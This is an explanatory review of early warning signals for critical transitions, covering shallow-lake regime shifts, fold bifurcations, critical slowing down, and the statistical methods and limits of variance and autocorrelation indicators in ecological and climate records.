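# Early warning signals of critical transitions, from ecosystems and markets to populations of AI agents

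## What a critical transition is

A critical transition is an abrupt and often hard-to-reverse change in a system's state that happens when a slowly changing condition passes a threshold. Ecologists use the term for changes in lakes, reefs and fish stocks, and climate scientists use it for changes in ocean currents. Others have applied it to epileptic seizures, market crashes and, lately, populations of interacting AI agents. These transitions are hard to foresee because the system may look much the same until it reaches the threshold. Early warning signals are meant to show that the threshold is near. In theory, many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach it, so their fluctuations grow larger and last longer even while the average still looks normal.

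### A lake that turned turbid

Lake Veluwe, in the centre of the Netherlands, formed in 1957 as a by-product of land reclamation. It covers about 30 square kilometres and averages 1.5 metres deep. In its early years the bottom was visible everywhere, even in summer, and stoneworts (large algae that grow like underwater plants) covered much of it. Waste-water treatment plants and farm streams kept adding phosphorus. In the late 1960s, with phosphorus above 0.20 milligrams per litre, the stoneworts disappeared, and from 1971 blooms of cyanobacteria clouded the water all year.

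Clearing the lake took much longer, according to some thirty years of monitoring reported in *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes*, by Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues. In 1979 the phosphorus load fell from more than 3 grams per square metre a year to about 1. Chlorophyll, the usual measure of algal abundance, promptly dropped from peaks above 200 micrograms per litre to around 50, but the water stayed murky. Stoneworts began to return to the shallowest parts some years after 1985, but the whole lake was clear again only from 1996. By then commercial fishing had removed about two thirds of the bream, a fish that feeds by digging in the mud. The stoneworts had vanished when phosphorus was above 0.20 milligrams per litre and returned when it was below 0.10.

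Feedback causes the gap, meaning that a change in the lake alters the conditions that produced it. *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes* (Scheffer, 2001) describes how a shallow lake's clear and murky states each maintain themselves. Plants hold the sediment down, take up nutrients and shelter the tiny animals that graze on algae, which keeps the water clear enough for plants to get the light they need. Without plants, waves and fish stir up the mud, the grazers have nowhere to hide from the fish, and the water is too dark for plants to return. Both states are stable, so the lake returns to the state it was in after a small disturbance.

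Phosphorus is the control parameter here, the slowly changing condition that moves the lake towards or away from a threshold. Over a middle range of phosphorus levels, the lake can be either clear or turbid, depending on its history. This dependence on history is called hysteresis. Because of it, reversing the last small increase in phosphorus that turned the lake turbid does not make it clear again.

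The standard picture is a ball in a hilly landscape. The ball's position represents the state of the lake, and each valley is a stable state. The hilltop between two valleys is an unstable state, since a ball balanced there rolls off at the slightest push. Adding phosphorus reshapes the landscape rather than pushing the ball. The wall of the clear-water valley flattens and the hilltop moves closer to the valley floor, until the two merge and the ball rolls down into the turbid valley.

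The ecologist C. S. Holling, who brought the concept of resilience into ecology in 1973, distinguished two meanings of it. In this picture, ecological resilience is the size of the push that the ball can take without leaving its valley, and engineering resilience is the speed at which it returns to the bottom after a small push. A manager wants to know the ecological resilience, but measuring it directly risks causing the collapse. Most early warning signals are attempts to infer it from engineering resilience, which is safe to measure because a tiny push is enough.

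Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues (2001), in *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems*, put the mechanism into one equation. Let x be the nutrients bound up in algae, which make the water turbid:

dx/dt = a − bx + r·f(x), where f(x) = xᵖ / (xᵖ + hᵖ)

Here a is the nutrient load, b is the rate at which nutrients leave the water, and r is the strength of recycling inside the lake. Recycling switches on around the level x = h, and more steeply when p is larger. Two stable states can exist only if r·f(x) rises faster than the loss bx at some x, which means the maximum of r·f′(x) must exceed b. With weaker feedback, the lake responds smoothly to changes in the nutrient load.

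The model shows hysteresis when, for example, b = r = h = 1 and p = 8. At a load of a = 0.5, the lake has a clear state near x = 0.50, a turbid state near x = 1.45, and an unstable state between them at x = 1. If the load rises slowly, the clear state persists until a is about 0.66, after which only the turbid state remains. If the load then falls, the lake stays turbid until a is about 0.39.

Researchers dispute whether shallow lakes in general behave this way. Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, examined 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the north-eastern United States. If two distinct states were common, averaging several years of data for each lake should separate the lakes into two clusters, but they found only one. They also found a straight-line relation between nutrients and chlorophyll, which tightened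 with averaging. For the 99 lakes with five years of records, phosphorus explained about 70 per cent of the variation in chlorophyll in single years and 83 per cent in five-year means.

This is a serious objection to treating two algal states as the rule. It is weaker against Lake Veluwe, where chlorophyll also followed phosphorus down quickly, because the hysteresis there was in the plants and in the sediment that wind and bream kept stirring up. A test on chlorophyll could well miss that. Still, Veluwe is one lake, and Ibelings and colleagues concede that field data alone could not formally demonstrate cause and effect. They had to estimate the stonewort cover for the 1960s from counts of the birds that ate it. More generally, a large jump proves little, because a system without alternative states can also change steeply. A demonstrated feedback also proves little, because it may be too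 weak to create a second state. Scheffer and colleagues made both points themselves in 2001.

### The fold bifurcation

A bifurcation is a value of the control parameter at which the number or the stability of a system's states changes. Both thresholds in the lake equation are fold bifurcations, points at which a stable state meets an unstable one and both vanish. The simplest equation with a fold is

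dx/dt = m − x²

where x is the state and m the control parameter. For positive m, the rate of change is zero at x = √m and at x = −√m. Slightly above √m, x² is larger than m and x falls; slightly below, x rises. So √m is stable. Around −√m the signs are the other way round, and any deviation grows. As m sinks the two states approach each other, and at m = 0 they meet. For negative m the right-hand side is negative everywhere, and x runs off downwards without limit. In a real lake some other stable state would catch it, but the equation describes only the neighbourhood of the threshold and leaves that state out.

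The same equation gives the speed of recovery. Displace the system a little, to x = √m + e. Then

de/dt = m − (√m + e)² = −2√m·e − e²

and for small e the last term hardly matters. The deviation decays exponentially, with a recovery rate of 2√m. At m = 1 the rate is 2; at m = 0.01 it is 0.2, so the same small disturbance lasts ten times as long. This fall of the recovery rate towards zero is critical slowing down.

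The distance from the stable state to the unstable one is also 2√m. In this model, Holling's two kinds of resilience therefore shrink in exact proportion, so the recovery from a small push can indicate how large a push the system can withstand. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues derive the same proportionality for a closely related equation in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*. They report that in more realistic models the recovery rate still falls steadily as the valley narrows, often almost linearly, and that the slowing typically starts far from the threshold. The early start matters in practice because a signal that appeared only just before the transition would come too late to be useful.

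Transcritical and Hopf bifurcations also come up often. In a transcritical bifurcation, two states meet and exchange stability, as when the healthy level of a population falls to zero and extinction becomes the stable state. In a Hopf bifurcation, a steady state becomes unstable and the system starts to oscillate. As a system approaches either one, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances.

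### Three causes of a transition

A system can also leave its state while that state is still stable. In a noise-induced transition, a random shock pushes the ball over the hill. In 1947 a hurricane wiped out the water plants of Lake Apopka in Florida, which probably triggered the collapse of the lake's water quality. Gradual changes in the surrounding farmland had already made the lake vulnerable. In the cases that Scheffer and colleagues reviewed, a conspicuous event such as a storm, a fire or an epidemic usually set off the shift after a slow loss of resilience.

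For the fold equation, dx/dt = m − x², the landscape is the curve x³/3 − mx, whose downhill slope equals dx/dt. The hilltop stands (4/3)·m^(3/2) above the valley floor. Cutting m to a quarter halves the recovery rate but lowers the hill to an eighth of its height. A system that fluctuates therefore tends to jump somewhat before the bifurcation, which makes it hard to separate the effect of noise from that of the approaching bifurcation. A transition is clearly noise-induced when m has not changed and the shock was large enough to carry the system over the hilltop.

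Speed is the third cause. In a rate-induced transition conditions change faster than the system can follow. Suppose that m stays fixed while the whole landscape slides along at speed c:

dx/dt = m − (x − ct)²

Freeze this at any moment and there is a perfectly good stable state, at x = ct + √m. Now let y = x − ct be the position of the system relative to the moving landscape. Then

dy/dt = m − c − y²

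which is the fold equation again, with m − c in place of m. If c is smaller than m, the system trails a fixed distance behind the moving state. If c is larger, it drops further and further back and goes over the hilltop, though the valley never closed. The danger depends on the pace of change, and a slower change over the same distance would have done no harm.

The three causes matter for warnings because theory predicts critical slowing down only when a system gradually approaches a bifurcation. A transition caused by a sudden shock or a fast change in conditions may happen without it.

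### From catastrophe theory to early warnings

The mathematics of critical transitions is much older than the study of their early warning signals. Henri Poincaré founded bifurcation theory, and in the 1960s and 1970s René Thom built on it to develop catastrophe theory, which describes how tiny changes in a control parameter can produce sudden jumps. Christopher Zeeman popularised it. According to the review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (2026), which has not yet been peer reviewed, the theory then fell out of use under severe criticism, and later attempts to apply it widely failed because the variables of the real phenomena did not correspond to those of the model.

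The idea of looking for advance signs survived. Kefi (2013) traces it to Gilmore, who wrote of "catastrophe flags" in 1981. *A universal law of the characteristic return time near thresholds* (Wissel, 1984) gave the central result for ecology, that the time a system needs to return to its stable state grows without bound as it nears a threshold. The idea later became attractive because a law of this kind holds for systems as different as lakes and lasers.

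Ecologists took a long time to make use of it. In 2001, Scheffer and colleagues wrote that catastrophic shifts typically come unannounced and that early warnings of them are difficult to obtain. Eight years later, Marten Scheffer and Stephen Carpenter, who had both worked on the 2001 paper, proposed with eight others in *Nature* that generic early warnings may exist. The two positions are closer than they sound, because the earlier remark concerned the level of the system, which changes little before the jump, while the later proposal concerned the fluctuations around that level. Slower recovery should increase the variance of these fluctuations and their autocorrelation (how closely successive measurements resemble each other). Computing these indicators doesn't require a model of the particular system. Scheffer and colleagues acknowledged that the evidence in 2009 was thin. Most of the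 work used simple models, and the experimental proof of slowing down at bifurcations came from lasers and neurons under laboratory control.

### Existence, detection and use

Much of the later argument over early warnings conflates three questions that *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) separates. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the next. The first is dynamical plausibility, whether the system can undergo the kind of transition that theory expects a signal to precede. The second is detectability, whether anyone can recover the signal from the available measurements, with their gaps, noise and limited length. The third is predictive utility. A rising indicator is useful only if it is specific to systems that are about to change, comes early enough to act on, and adds something to what a plain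 look at the system's condition would show.

Their own case, the collapse of honeybee colonies, shows that the answers can differ widely. In three mathematical models of a colony, a rising death rate leads to collapse through a transcritical bifurcation, so slowing down should occur. When they simulated one of these models, a year of data showed no lasting, statistically significant trend in variance or autocorrelation at any sampling rate. With frequent enough sampling, trends became detectable after about 1,600 days, which is far too long for a beekeeper. They also analyzed temperature records from ten real hives in northern Italy, five of them infested with parasitic mites. Variance and autocorrelation often rose, particularly in the infested hives, but they rose in healthy hives too. Both measures predicted which colonies would die about as well as chance or worse, and the falling average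 temperature was a slightly better predictor.

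## Why variance and autocorrelation rise, and how an alarm is computed

An observer can learn how fast a lake or an ocean current recovers without disturbing it, because weather and chance events disturb it constantly. The effect of each small shock fades at the recovery rate. When that rate is low, new shocks arrive before the effects of the old ones have faded. The deviations accumulate, which raises the variance, and each measurement more closely resembles the one before it, which raises the autocorrelation.

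### The formulas behind the two main indicators

To put numbers on this, hold the control parameter fixed for a moment and let f(x) be the rate at which the state x changes when nothing disturbs it. With random shocks of strength s, the equation becomes

dx = f(x) dt + s dW

where dW stands for white noise, a stream of independent random pushes with mean zero and variance dt. Let x* be the stable state, where f is zero, and let e = x − x* be the deviation from it. Close to x*, f is nearly a straight line. It slopes downwards, because deviations from a stable state shrink, and if the slope is −a, then

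de = −a·e dt + s dW

Mathematicians call this an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. The number a is the recovery rate.

The variance V follows from a balance. In a short time dt, recovery shrinks every deviation by the factor 1 − a dt, which lowers the variance by about 2aV dt. Meanwhile the shocks add s² dt. The variance stops changing when the loss equals the gain, so 2aV = s² and

V = s²/(2a)

For the autocorrelation, suppose that someone measures the system at regular intervals of length Δ. Between two measurements a deviation decays, on average, to the fraction exp(−aΔ) of its size. The rest of the second measurement comes from shocks that arrived in between and are unrelated to the first. The lag-1 autocorrelation is therefore

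ρ = exp(−aΔ)

Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues (2026) give the same two results in *Conditions for Skilful Spatial and Temporal Tipping Point Early Warning Signals*. As a falls towards zero, V grows without limit and ρ approaches 1.

In the fold equation, dx/dt = m − x², the recovery rate is a = 2√m. With a sampling interval of 0.5, the indicators change as follows on the way to the threshold at m = 0:

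| m | Recovery rate a | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Variance, relative to m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.61 | 2 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.82 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 10 |

The autocorrelation depends heavily on the interval between measurements. With an interval of 5 instead of 0.5, it would rise from almost zero to 0.37 over the same range of m. A value of 0.37 can therefore come from a system far from its threshold or close to it. For this reason, *Early warning of climate tipping points from critical slowing down* (Lenton, Livina and colleagues, 2012) treats an upward trend as the warning and disregards the level.

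The variance has a different weakness because it depends on the strength of the shocks. If s doubles, V quadruples, though the system is no less stable. The autocorrelation formula doesn't contain s. Both indicators depend on the same a, and Lenton and colleagues point out that they are not independent near a fold, so a rise in both should not be counted as two separate pieces of evidence. If the shocks keep a constant strength, both have to rise, so when only one does, some assumption of the model is wrong.

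*From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026) lists four such assumptions: the system passes slowly through a bifurcation, the noise is simple and weak, there is enough good data, and conditions keep changing in the same direction. Clarke and colleagues count the passage as slow when the ratio of the system's response time to the time over which conditions change is small. Taking 50 years for present climate change, they put this ratio at 0.3 to 6 for the Atlantic overturning circulation, the currents that carry warm water north, and at 20 to 300 for the Greenland ice sheet.

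The fold equation also shows why the noise must be weak. With s = 0.01, the standard deviation of the fluctuations is 1/400 of the distance to the hilltop at m = 1 and about 1/13 at m = 0.01. The straight-line approximation gets worse as the fluctuations grow relative to that distance. The infinite variance that the formula gives at the threshold never occurs, because a shock carries the system over the hilltop first.

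### Skewness, reddening and flickering

*Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series* (Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012) collects more than a dozen indicators and methods. Many of them measure the same loss of recovery in another way, or detect effects that the straight-line approximation leaves out.

Skewness, the lopsidedness of a distribution, belongs to the latter group. For the fold equation, the approximation drops the −e² term from the rate at which a deviation changes. That term speeds up the return from above the stable state and slows the return from below, where the hilltop lies. The system therefore spends more time below the stable state, and the distribution of measurements grows a tail on that side. Skewness can rise or fall before a transition, depending on whether the alternative state lies above or below the present one.

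Spectral reddening is a shift of the fluctuations towards low frequencies, named after the red, low-frequency end of visible light. For the process above, the power of the fluctuations at frequency ω is proportional to s²/(a² + ω²). When a falls from 2 to 0.2, the power at the lowest frequencies becomes a hundred times larger, while the power at the highest frequencies hardly changes. A common measure of reddening is the ratio of low-frequency to high-frequency power.

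Flickering occurs when shocks are strong enough to push the system into the alternative state and back before it settles there. This increases the variance and the number of extreme values, but the formulas for V and ρ don't apply because the system no longer stays near one stable state.

### From a record to an alarm

Real records are short and uneven, and their averages drift, so an analyst has to make several choices before computing anything. Most analysts still make roughly the same choices as Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues did in *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change* (2008). According to the paper, nobody had yet found significant slowing down before a shift in real data. Dakos and colleagues looked for it in eight records from ice and sediment cores, each ending in an abrupt change of climate. The oldest shift was the formation of the Earth's ice caps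 about 34 million years ago, and the most recent was the change from savanna to desert in North Africa about 5,000 years ago. The other six were the ends of four glaciations, the Bølling–Allerød warming near the end of the last ice age, and the end of the Younger Dryas, a cold period that followed that warming.

They cut off each record just before the shift, choosing the point by eye and erring on the early side because measurements from the shift itself would have raised the autocorrelation. They then interpolated the data to equal time steps.

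The next step is to remove the trend. In a record that drifts slowly upwards, neighbouring values resemble each other even if the system recovers instantly, so drift alone can produce a high autocorrelation. The usual remedy is to fit a smooth curve to the data, subtract it and analyse the residuals. Each point on the curve is a weighted average of the measurements around it, with weights that follow a bell curve whose width is called the bandwidth. If the bandwidth is too narrow, the curve follows the fluctuations, and subtracting it removes the slow ones that carry the signal, while too wide a bandwidth leaves some of the drift in the residuals.

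The analyst then computes the indicator in a moving window. Dakos and colleagues used a window half as long as the record. In each window, they fitted a straight line that predicts each residual from the previous one, and the line's slope estimates the lag-1 autocorrelation. Moving the window forward step by step produces a series of these estimates that shows how the autocorrelation changes. A long window gives steadier estimates, but it mixes old conditions with new ones and leaves a shorter series in which to detect a trend.

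Kendall's tau measures the trend in that new series. It compares every value with every later value:

τ = (number of rising pairs − number of falling pairs) / (number of pairs)

Suppose five successive windows give autocorrelations of 0.70, 0.74, 0.72, 0.78 and 0.80. Of the ten pairs, nine rise and one falls, so τ is 0.8. A series that only rises has a τ of 1, and one that only falls has a τ of −1. τ measures how consistently the indicator rises, not how far. For example, the Younger Dryas record has a τ of 0.69, although Dakos and colleagues plot its autocorrelation between only about 0.962 and 0.970. By the formula for ρ, a rise across that range means the recovery rate fell by about a fifth.

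A large τ can easily arise by chance in a moving-window indicator, because neighbouring windows share nearly all their data. One unusual stretch of the record affects many windows in a row and looks like a trend. The variance of τ without a trend is 2(2n + 5)/(9n(n − 1)) only if the n values are independent. For a hundred independent values, the standard deviation is about 0.07, so a τ of 0.3 would look like overwhelming evidence of a trend.

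Chen, Ghadami and Epureanu (2022), in *Practical guide to using Kendall's τ*, measured the effect on a simulated population under harvesting. They kept the harvesting pressure constant, well below the threshold, so any trend arose by chance. They computed the variance of each of 400 simulated records in moving windows of different lengths, and used Kendall's τ to measure its trend. With a window covering 5 per cent of the record, they found the τ that exceeded 90 per cent of the values from these records. The same τ exceeded only 60 per cent of the values when the window covered half the record. Dakos and colleagues used a window of half the record, which is still common. *Early-warning signals for infectious diseases with a social-media compartment*, a 2026 study of a simulated epidemic, uses that window length with the same kind of smoothing and Kendall's τ.

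The usual way to judge τ is to compare the real record with surrogates, which are artificial records that share some of its properties but contain no approach to a threshold. The analyst repeats the whole computation on many surrogates and counts how often τ is at least as high as in the real record. Dakos and colleagues made 1,000 surrogates of each of three kinds for every record. For the first kind, they drew the residuals at random, which keeps their distribution but destroys their order. For the second, they kept the strength of each frequency and scrambled the timing, which preserves the average autocorrelation. They generated the third from a simple model with the same variance and autocorrelation as the data, in which each value is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus noise.

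The result depends on what the surrogates preserve. Du Plessis and colleagues cite Ben-Yami and others, who argue that scrambling the timing may be unsuitable for records with gaps, and that a model in which each value depends on the previous two might be better. Chen and colleagues recommend a corrected formula instead of surrogates. It widens the expected spread of τ according to how strongly the indicator's values depend on one another. In their simulations, it came much closer to the true spread than the standard formula did, and it needs only one record, which is usually all an analyst has.

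The last step is to set the threshold at which a result counts as an alarm. One could require, for example, that fewer than 5 per cent of the surrogates reach the observed τ. The epidemic study counts any positive τ as an alarm, but a real monitoring system would need something stricter, since about half of all records without a trend have a positive τ. The threshold can be set anywhere between always sounding the alarm and never sounding it, and Du Plessis and colleagues argue that the best choice depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a missed transition. They also insist that a warning include a time limit, because without one it can never turn out to be wrong, so nobody can measure how good it is.

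### What the eight climate records showed

Autocorrelation rose before all eight shifts. The trend was strongest before the formation of the ice caps (Kendall's τ = 0.83), the end of the last glaciation (0.80) and the end of the Younger Dryas (0.69). In the other five records, τ ranged from 0.17 to 0.59. All eight trends were significant by the ordinary test for Kendall's τ.

Using the surrogates, Dakos and colleagues found that chance was a very unlikely explanation for the three strongest trends, but that about half of the eight may well have arisen by chance. In that half they named North Africa, the Bølling–Allerød warming and the ends of two older glaciations. The three strongest trends came from the only records with more than 450 points; the other five had about 150 or fewer. The North African record had only about 30 points before the shift, spaced almost a century apart, and its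 estimated autocorrelation was mostly negative. The formula exp(−aΔ) can't produce a negative number, so the quantity that rose in that record is unlikely to be the one the theory describes.

Fisher's method combines the eight probabilities to test whether chance alone could have produced all of them. The combined probability was below 0.003 for every kind of surrogate. This is good evidence that at least some of the trends were real, but a few strong records are enough to produce such a result, so it lends little support to the weak ones.

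The study also tested the method on three climate models driven slowly across a known fold. τ was between 0.87 and 0.91, which shows that the method can detect slowing down when it is present. The study can't show how often the method detects slowing down when there is none, because all eight records ended in a shift and no stretches of stable climate were included for comparison.

### How the settings can make or erase a trend

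Dakos and colleagues didn't tune the settings to get the best result. They reported that other bandwidths and windows would have produced even stronger trends in their three longest records. That is to their credit, but it also shows how much the strength of a trend can depend on the analyst's choice of settings.

Four years later Lenton and colleagues, among them Dakos and Scheffer, systematically tested how these choices affect the results. They took three of the eight climate records and three simulations in which the Atlantic overturning circulation collapses, and varied the bandwidth and the window, the latter from a quarter to three quarters of the record. As a cross-check they added detrended fluctuation analysis, which infers the system's memory from how quickly fluctuations grow with the length of the stretch measured. The table gives the average τ over all settings, with its standard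 deviation.

| Record | Autocorrelation | Detrended fluctuation analysis | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the last glaciation, Antarctica | 0.00 ± 0.32 | −0.21 ± 0.09 | −0.48 ± 0.31 |
| Bølling–Allerød warming, Greenland | 0.04 ± 0.18 | 0.09 ± 0.05 | 0.45 ± 0.17 |
| End of the Younger Dryas, tropical Atlantic | 0.42 ± 0.22 | 0.37 ± 0.06 | −0.31 ± 0.16 |
| CLIMBER-2 simulation | 0.64 ± 0.24 | 0.65 ± 0.10 | 0.79 ± 0.16 |
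| GENIE-1 simulation | 0.97 ± 0.03 | 0.25 ± 0.14 | 0.98 ± 0.03 |
| GENIE-2 simulation | 0.58 ± 0.21 | 0.43 ± 0.09 | −0.07 ± 0.31 |

The end of the last glaciation was one of the three convincing cases in 2008, with a τ of 0.80, but its average τ over the full range of settings is zero. That average somewhat overstates the problem because it includes bandwidths so wide that the curve visibly fails to follow the trend in the data. All the negative values of τ for autocorrelation came from bandwidths above 70, which a sensible analyst would have ruled out. But detrended fluctuation analysis, which doesn't need a bandwidth, also gave a falling trend at every window length. Lenton and colleagues concluded that the earlier finding did not appear robust.

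In GENIE-2, the most complex of the three models, a narrow bandwidth reversed the trend, whereas a wide one had done so in the Antarctic record. The model's atmosphere disturbs the ocean circulation from year to year, and a narrow bandwidth leaves little but these fast fluctuations, which carry no information about the approaching collapse. With yearly data, the autocorrelation rose only if the bandwidth exceeded about a tenth of the record. Averaging the data over five years made the rise robust. An analyst therefore can't choose the bandwidth by a fixed rule, and needs to know which fluctuations belong to the part of the system that might tip.

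Variance fell in the Younger Dryas, the climate record that held up best. If the shocks had stayed equally strong, a one-fifth fall in the recovery rate should have raised the variance by about a quarter. Lenton and colleagues suggest that the shocks weakened because the ice sheets had become more stable and released less irregular pulses of meltwater. For the Bølling–Allerød warming, where variance rose, they suggest that the pulses grew stronger. The Younger Dryas explanation could well be right, but they proposed it after seeing the result. It needs independent evidence about the meltwater, because changes in the pulses could explain either a rise or a fall in variance.

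Too few measurements can hide a trend, as can a badly chosen bandwidth. Chen and colleagues simulated 400 populations with 20,000 measurements each while harvesting gradually increased, then thinned out the records and detrended them. With at least 2,000 measurements, τ was mostly positive, as it should be. With 200 or fewer, positive and negative values were about equally common. The test was hard because harvesting rose only from 0.6 to 1.1, well below the threshold of 2.60. Still, five of the eight climate records had fewer than 200 measurements.

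All this makes an analysis after the event look better than a forecast would have. Unlike someone watching in real time, the analyst already knows that a transition happened and where to cut the record. With many combinations of indicator, window and bandwidth available, it is easy to settle on one that works, even in good faith. Lenton and colleagues mention a laboratory experiment on extinction by Drake and Griffen (2010) in which a combined indicator gave early warning, but the combination was chosen after it was known which populations had collapsed. In real time, the smooth curve is also less certain at the end of the record, because the later measurements that would help to fix it don't exist yet. This may be a minor problem, since Lenton and colleagues got much the same results when they smoothed the data within each window separately.

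### A deliberate shift in Peter Lake

An experiment removes some of the advantage of hindsight, because researchers choose beforehand which system to push and can compare it with one they leave alone. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (Carpenter, Cole and colleagues, 2011) reports such an experiment in Peter and Paul, two neighbouring Michigan lakes separated only by an earthen dike. Carpenter had a stake in the idea because, according to *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, he and William Brock had earlier shown in theory that rising variance could precede a transition in a lake.

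Small fish that eat plankton dominated Peter Lake, while Paul Lake was dominated by a predator, the largemouth bass, with 200 to 330 adults. The plan was to make Peter resemble Paul by slowly adding bass. The bass would eat the small fish or drive them into hiding near the shore. Larger water fleas and other grazers would then multiply in the open water, and the algae would respond to the heavier grazing. Ecologists call this chain of effects a trophic cascade.

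Peter Lake had about 39 adult bass at the start. The team added 12 in July 2008 and 15 each in June and July 2009. The bass bred, and by late August 2009 the lake held an estimated 1,281 young bass. As these grew and began eating fish, the small fish declined. By mid-August 2010 the two lakes were similar in their numbers of small fish, their grazers and their chlorophyll.

The team sampled both lakes daily through each of the three summers, and floating sensors measured chlorophyll every five minutes. They computed the indicators over the preceding 28 days, so each value used only data available on that date. They also tried windows from 14 to 42 days, and the patterns were similar above 21 days and noisy below about 20. To estimate recovery, they fitted a line that predicts each day's chlorophyll from the previous day's and subtracted its slope from 1. The result is the share of a deviation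 that disappears in a day.

In Peter Lake, the variance was high for most of 2009 and early 2010. The recovery estimate was close to zero for most of July 2009 and again in 2010 until late July. Skewness swung widely, and the fluctuations shifted towards low frequencies. Paul Lake, which had the same weather, showed no comparable changes. In each of the three years before the experiment, Peter's chlorophyll had varied less, relative to its average, than Paul's.

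Carpenter and colleagues also considered whether an ordinary linear process could have produced the bursts of variance and the high autocorrelation. They fitted a linear model that allowed for such bursts to the chlorophyll data from each lake, then tested whether any pattern remained. They could reject a linear explanation for Peter Lake (p = 0.011) but not for Paul Lake (p = 0.184), though failing to reject it doesn't show that Paul Lake was linear.

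The Peter Lake experiment is stronger evidence than the climate records because the team knew the cause of the shift, had a reference lake, and had predicted from a model of Peter Lake that warnings would appear after the first addition of bass. But the evidence comes from one pair of lakes under conditions the team chose to be ideal. They pushed the lake slowly, measured precisely and sampled daily. They didn't set an alarm threshold in advance, so the experiment doesn't show when an alarm would have sounded.

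Carpenter and colleagues correctly report signals "more than a year before the food web transition was complete", but the food web was already changing by the summer of 2009. Chlorophyll was fluctuating widely, and grazers and algae in such a lake tend to boom and decline in cycles once the balance of fish shifts. Part of the high variance may therefore have been the transition itself rather than slow recovery ahead of it. The team didn't know the exact mechanism and couldn't say whether the lake had passed a fold. They also hadn't designed the experiment to test whether removing the bass in 2009, once the indicators had risen, would have stopped the shift.

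## Transitions that give no warning, and warnings without a transition

Variance and autocorrelation can stay flat before a collapse, and they can rise in a system that isn't about to collapse. Du Plessis and colleagues relate both kinds of error to the four assumptions behind the theory, and add that it is often unclear how to check whether a system meets them. Each assumption can fail in its own way:

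1. The system passes slowly through a bifurcation. If a shock or a fast change causes the transition instead, the recovery rate may never fall.
2. The noise is simple and weak. Noise that changes in strength or has a memory can move the indicators by itself.
3. There is enough good data. Short records can hide a real trend, and a system with several variables needs much more data than a system with one.
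4. The system is close enough to the bifurcation for a simple equation such as dx/dt = m − x² to describe it, and conditions keep changing slowly in the same direction. Otherwise today's trend is a poor guide to when the transition will come, or whether it will come at all.

### Jumps caused by noise

In a purely noise-induced transition, the landscape and the recovery rate stay the same. Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010) illustrated this in *Tipping points* with two simulations of a system that has two stable states. In the first, the control parameter moved steadily towards a fold while weak shocks disturbed the system. In the second, the parameter stayed fixed, and shocks two and a half times as strong eventually pushed the system into its other state. Variance and autocorrelation rose before the jump in the first simulation but stayed level in the second. Similarly, Lake Apopka's fluctuations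 before the hurricane might have shown that the lake was vulnerable, but they held no information about when the storm would come.

Ditlevsen and Johnsen then examined the Dansgaard–Oeschger events, abrupt jumps from a cold to a warmer climate during the last glacial period, in a finely resolved Greenland ice core. They found no significant rise in variance and autocorrelation before any of the events, and concluded that noise had caused the jumps. Flat indicators alone can't establish that. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2026), which Peter Ditlevsen also co-wrote, concludes that missing signals do not rule out an approaching bifurcation. The better evidence for noise is that the waiting times between events follow an exponential distribution, as they would if the chance of a jump did not depend on the time since the last one.

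Some records show rising indicators just before a random jump, and the ecologist J. M. Drake suggested using these indicators for forecasts. Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, tested the idea on an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which has only one stable state and so can't have a transition. They simulated thousands of records, kept those in which the state fell at least 3.6 standard deviations below its mean, and computed Kendall's τ for variance and autocorrelation over the stretch leading up to that point. The τ values for both indicators were clearly skewed towards positive numbers.

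Large random excursions are rare but fast. The wait for one grows exponentially with the square of its size, while its duration grows only with the logarithm of its size. During the excursion, most steps go in the same direction, which raises the autocorrelation, and the growing distance from the mean raises the variance. The apparent warning is therefore the beginning of the jump, and its lead time can't exceed the jump's short duration.

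An analyst who chooses historical records that end in a jump also selects for such excursions. Boettiger and Hastings call this the prosecutor's fallacy. The problem applies to the eight climate records that Dakos and colleagues studied. However, cutting the records off before the shift should have removed some of the bias, and several had too few measurements to capture a fast excursion.

### Conditions that change too fast

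When conditions change quickly, a system lags behind its moving stable state and no longer fluctuates around it. Ritchie, Kachhara and Ashwin (2026), in *Evaluating the skill of a geometric early warning for tipping*, tested the consequences in a model that reduces the Atlantic overturning circulation to the salinity of a few large boxes of water. They added fresh water at a rate that rose for 100 years, stayed at its peak for 300 or 400 years and then fell for 200. The peak never crossed a bifurcation. Without noise, the circulation survived the 300-year peak but collapsed after the 400-year one. With noise, some runs collapsed even after the shorter peak, so Ritchie and colleagues compared 100 runs that collapsed with 100 that didn't.

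While the flow of fresh water was rising, every indicator had an AUC of about 0.5, no better than chance. By year 400, as the flow began to fall, the salinity of the northern box almost perfectly separated the runs that collapsed from those that survived. The recovery rate's AUC was still about 0.5 and later fell below that. With the alarm threshold set to catch at least 95 per cent of the collapses, the recovery rate gave false alarms in roughly 80 per cent or more of the surviving runs at most dates.

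The comparison was a hard test of the recovery rate because both groups received the same fresh water, so their stability should have declined similarly, and because the 200-year window was twice as long as the initial rise. But comparing the groups with undisturbed runs would probably not have helped much, since Ritchie and colleagues saw no clear decline in the recovery rate in either group.

One proposed indicator is the system's distance from a moving boundary. The boundary separates states from which the ocean circulation will eventually recover from those in which it will collapse, given the fresh water still to come. Finding it requires a model of the system and the future course of the forcing, so the indicator is not generic. It was only slightly more accurate than northern salinity when the alarm threshold for each could be adjusted over time. Its practical advantage is that it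 works nearly as well with a fixed threshold of zero, whereas salinity does much worse with a fixed threshold.

A fast change can also prevent a transition, because conditions may cross a fold bifurcation and return before the system has time to leave its old state. Critical slowing down before such an overshoot correctly indicates the bifurcation, though no transition follows.

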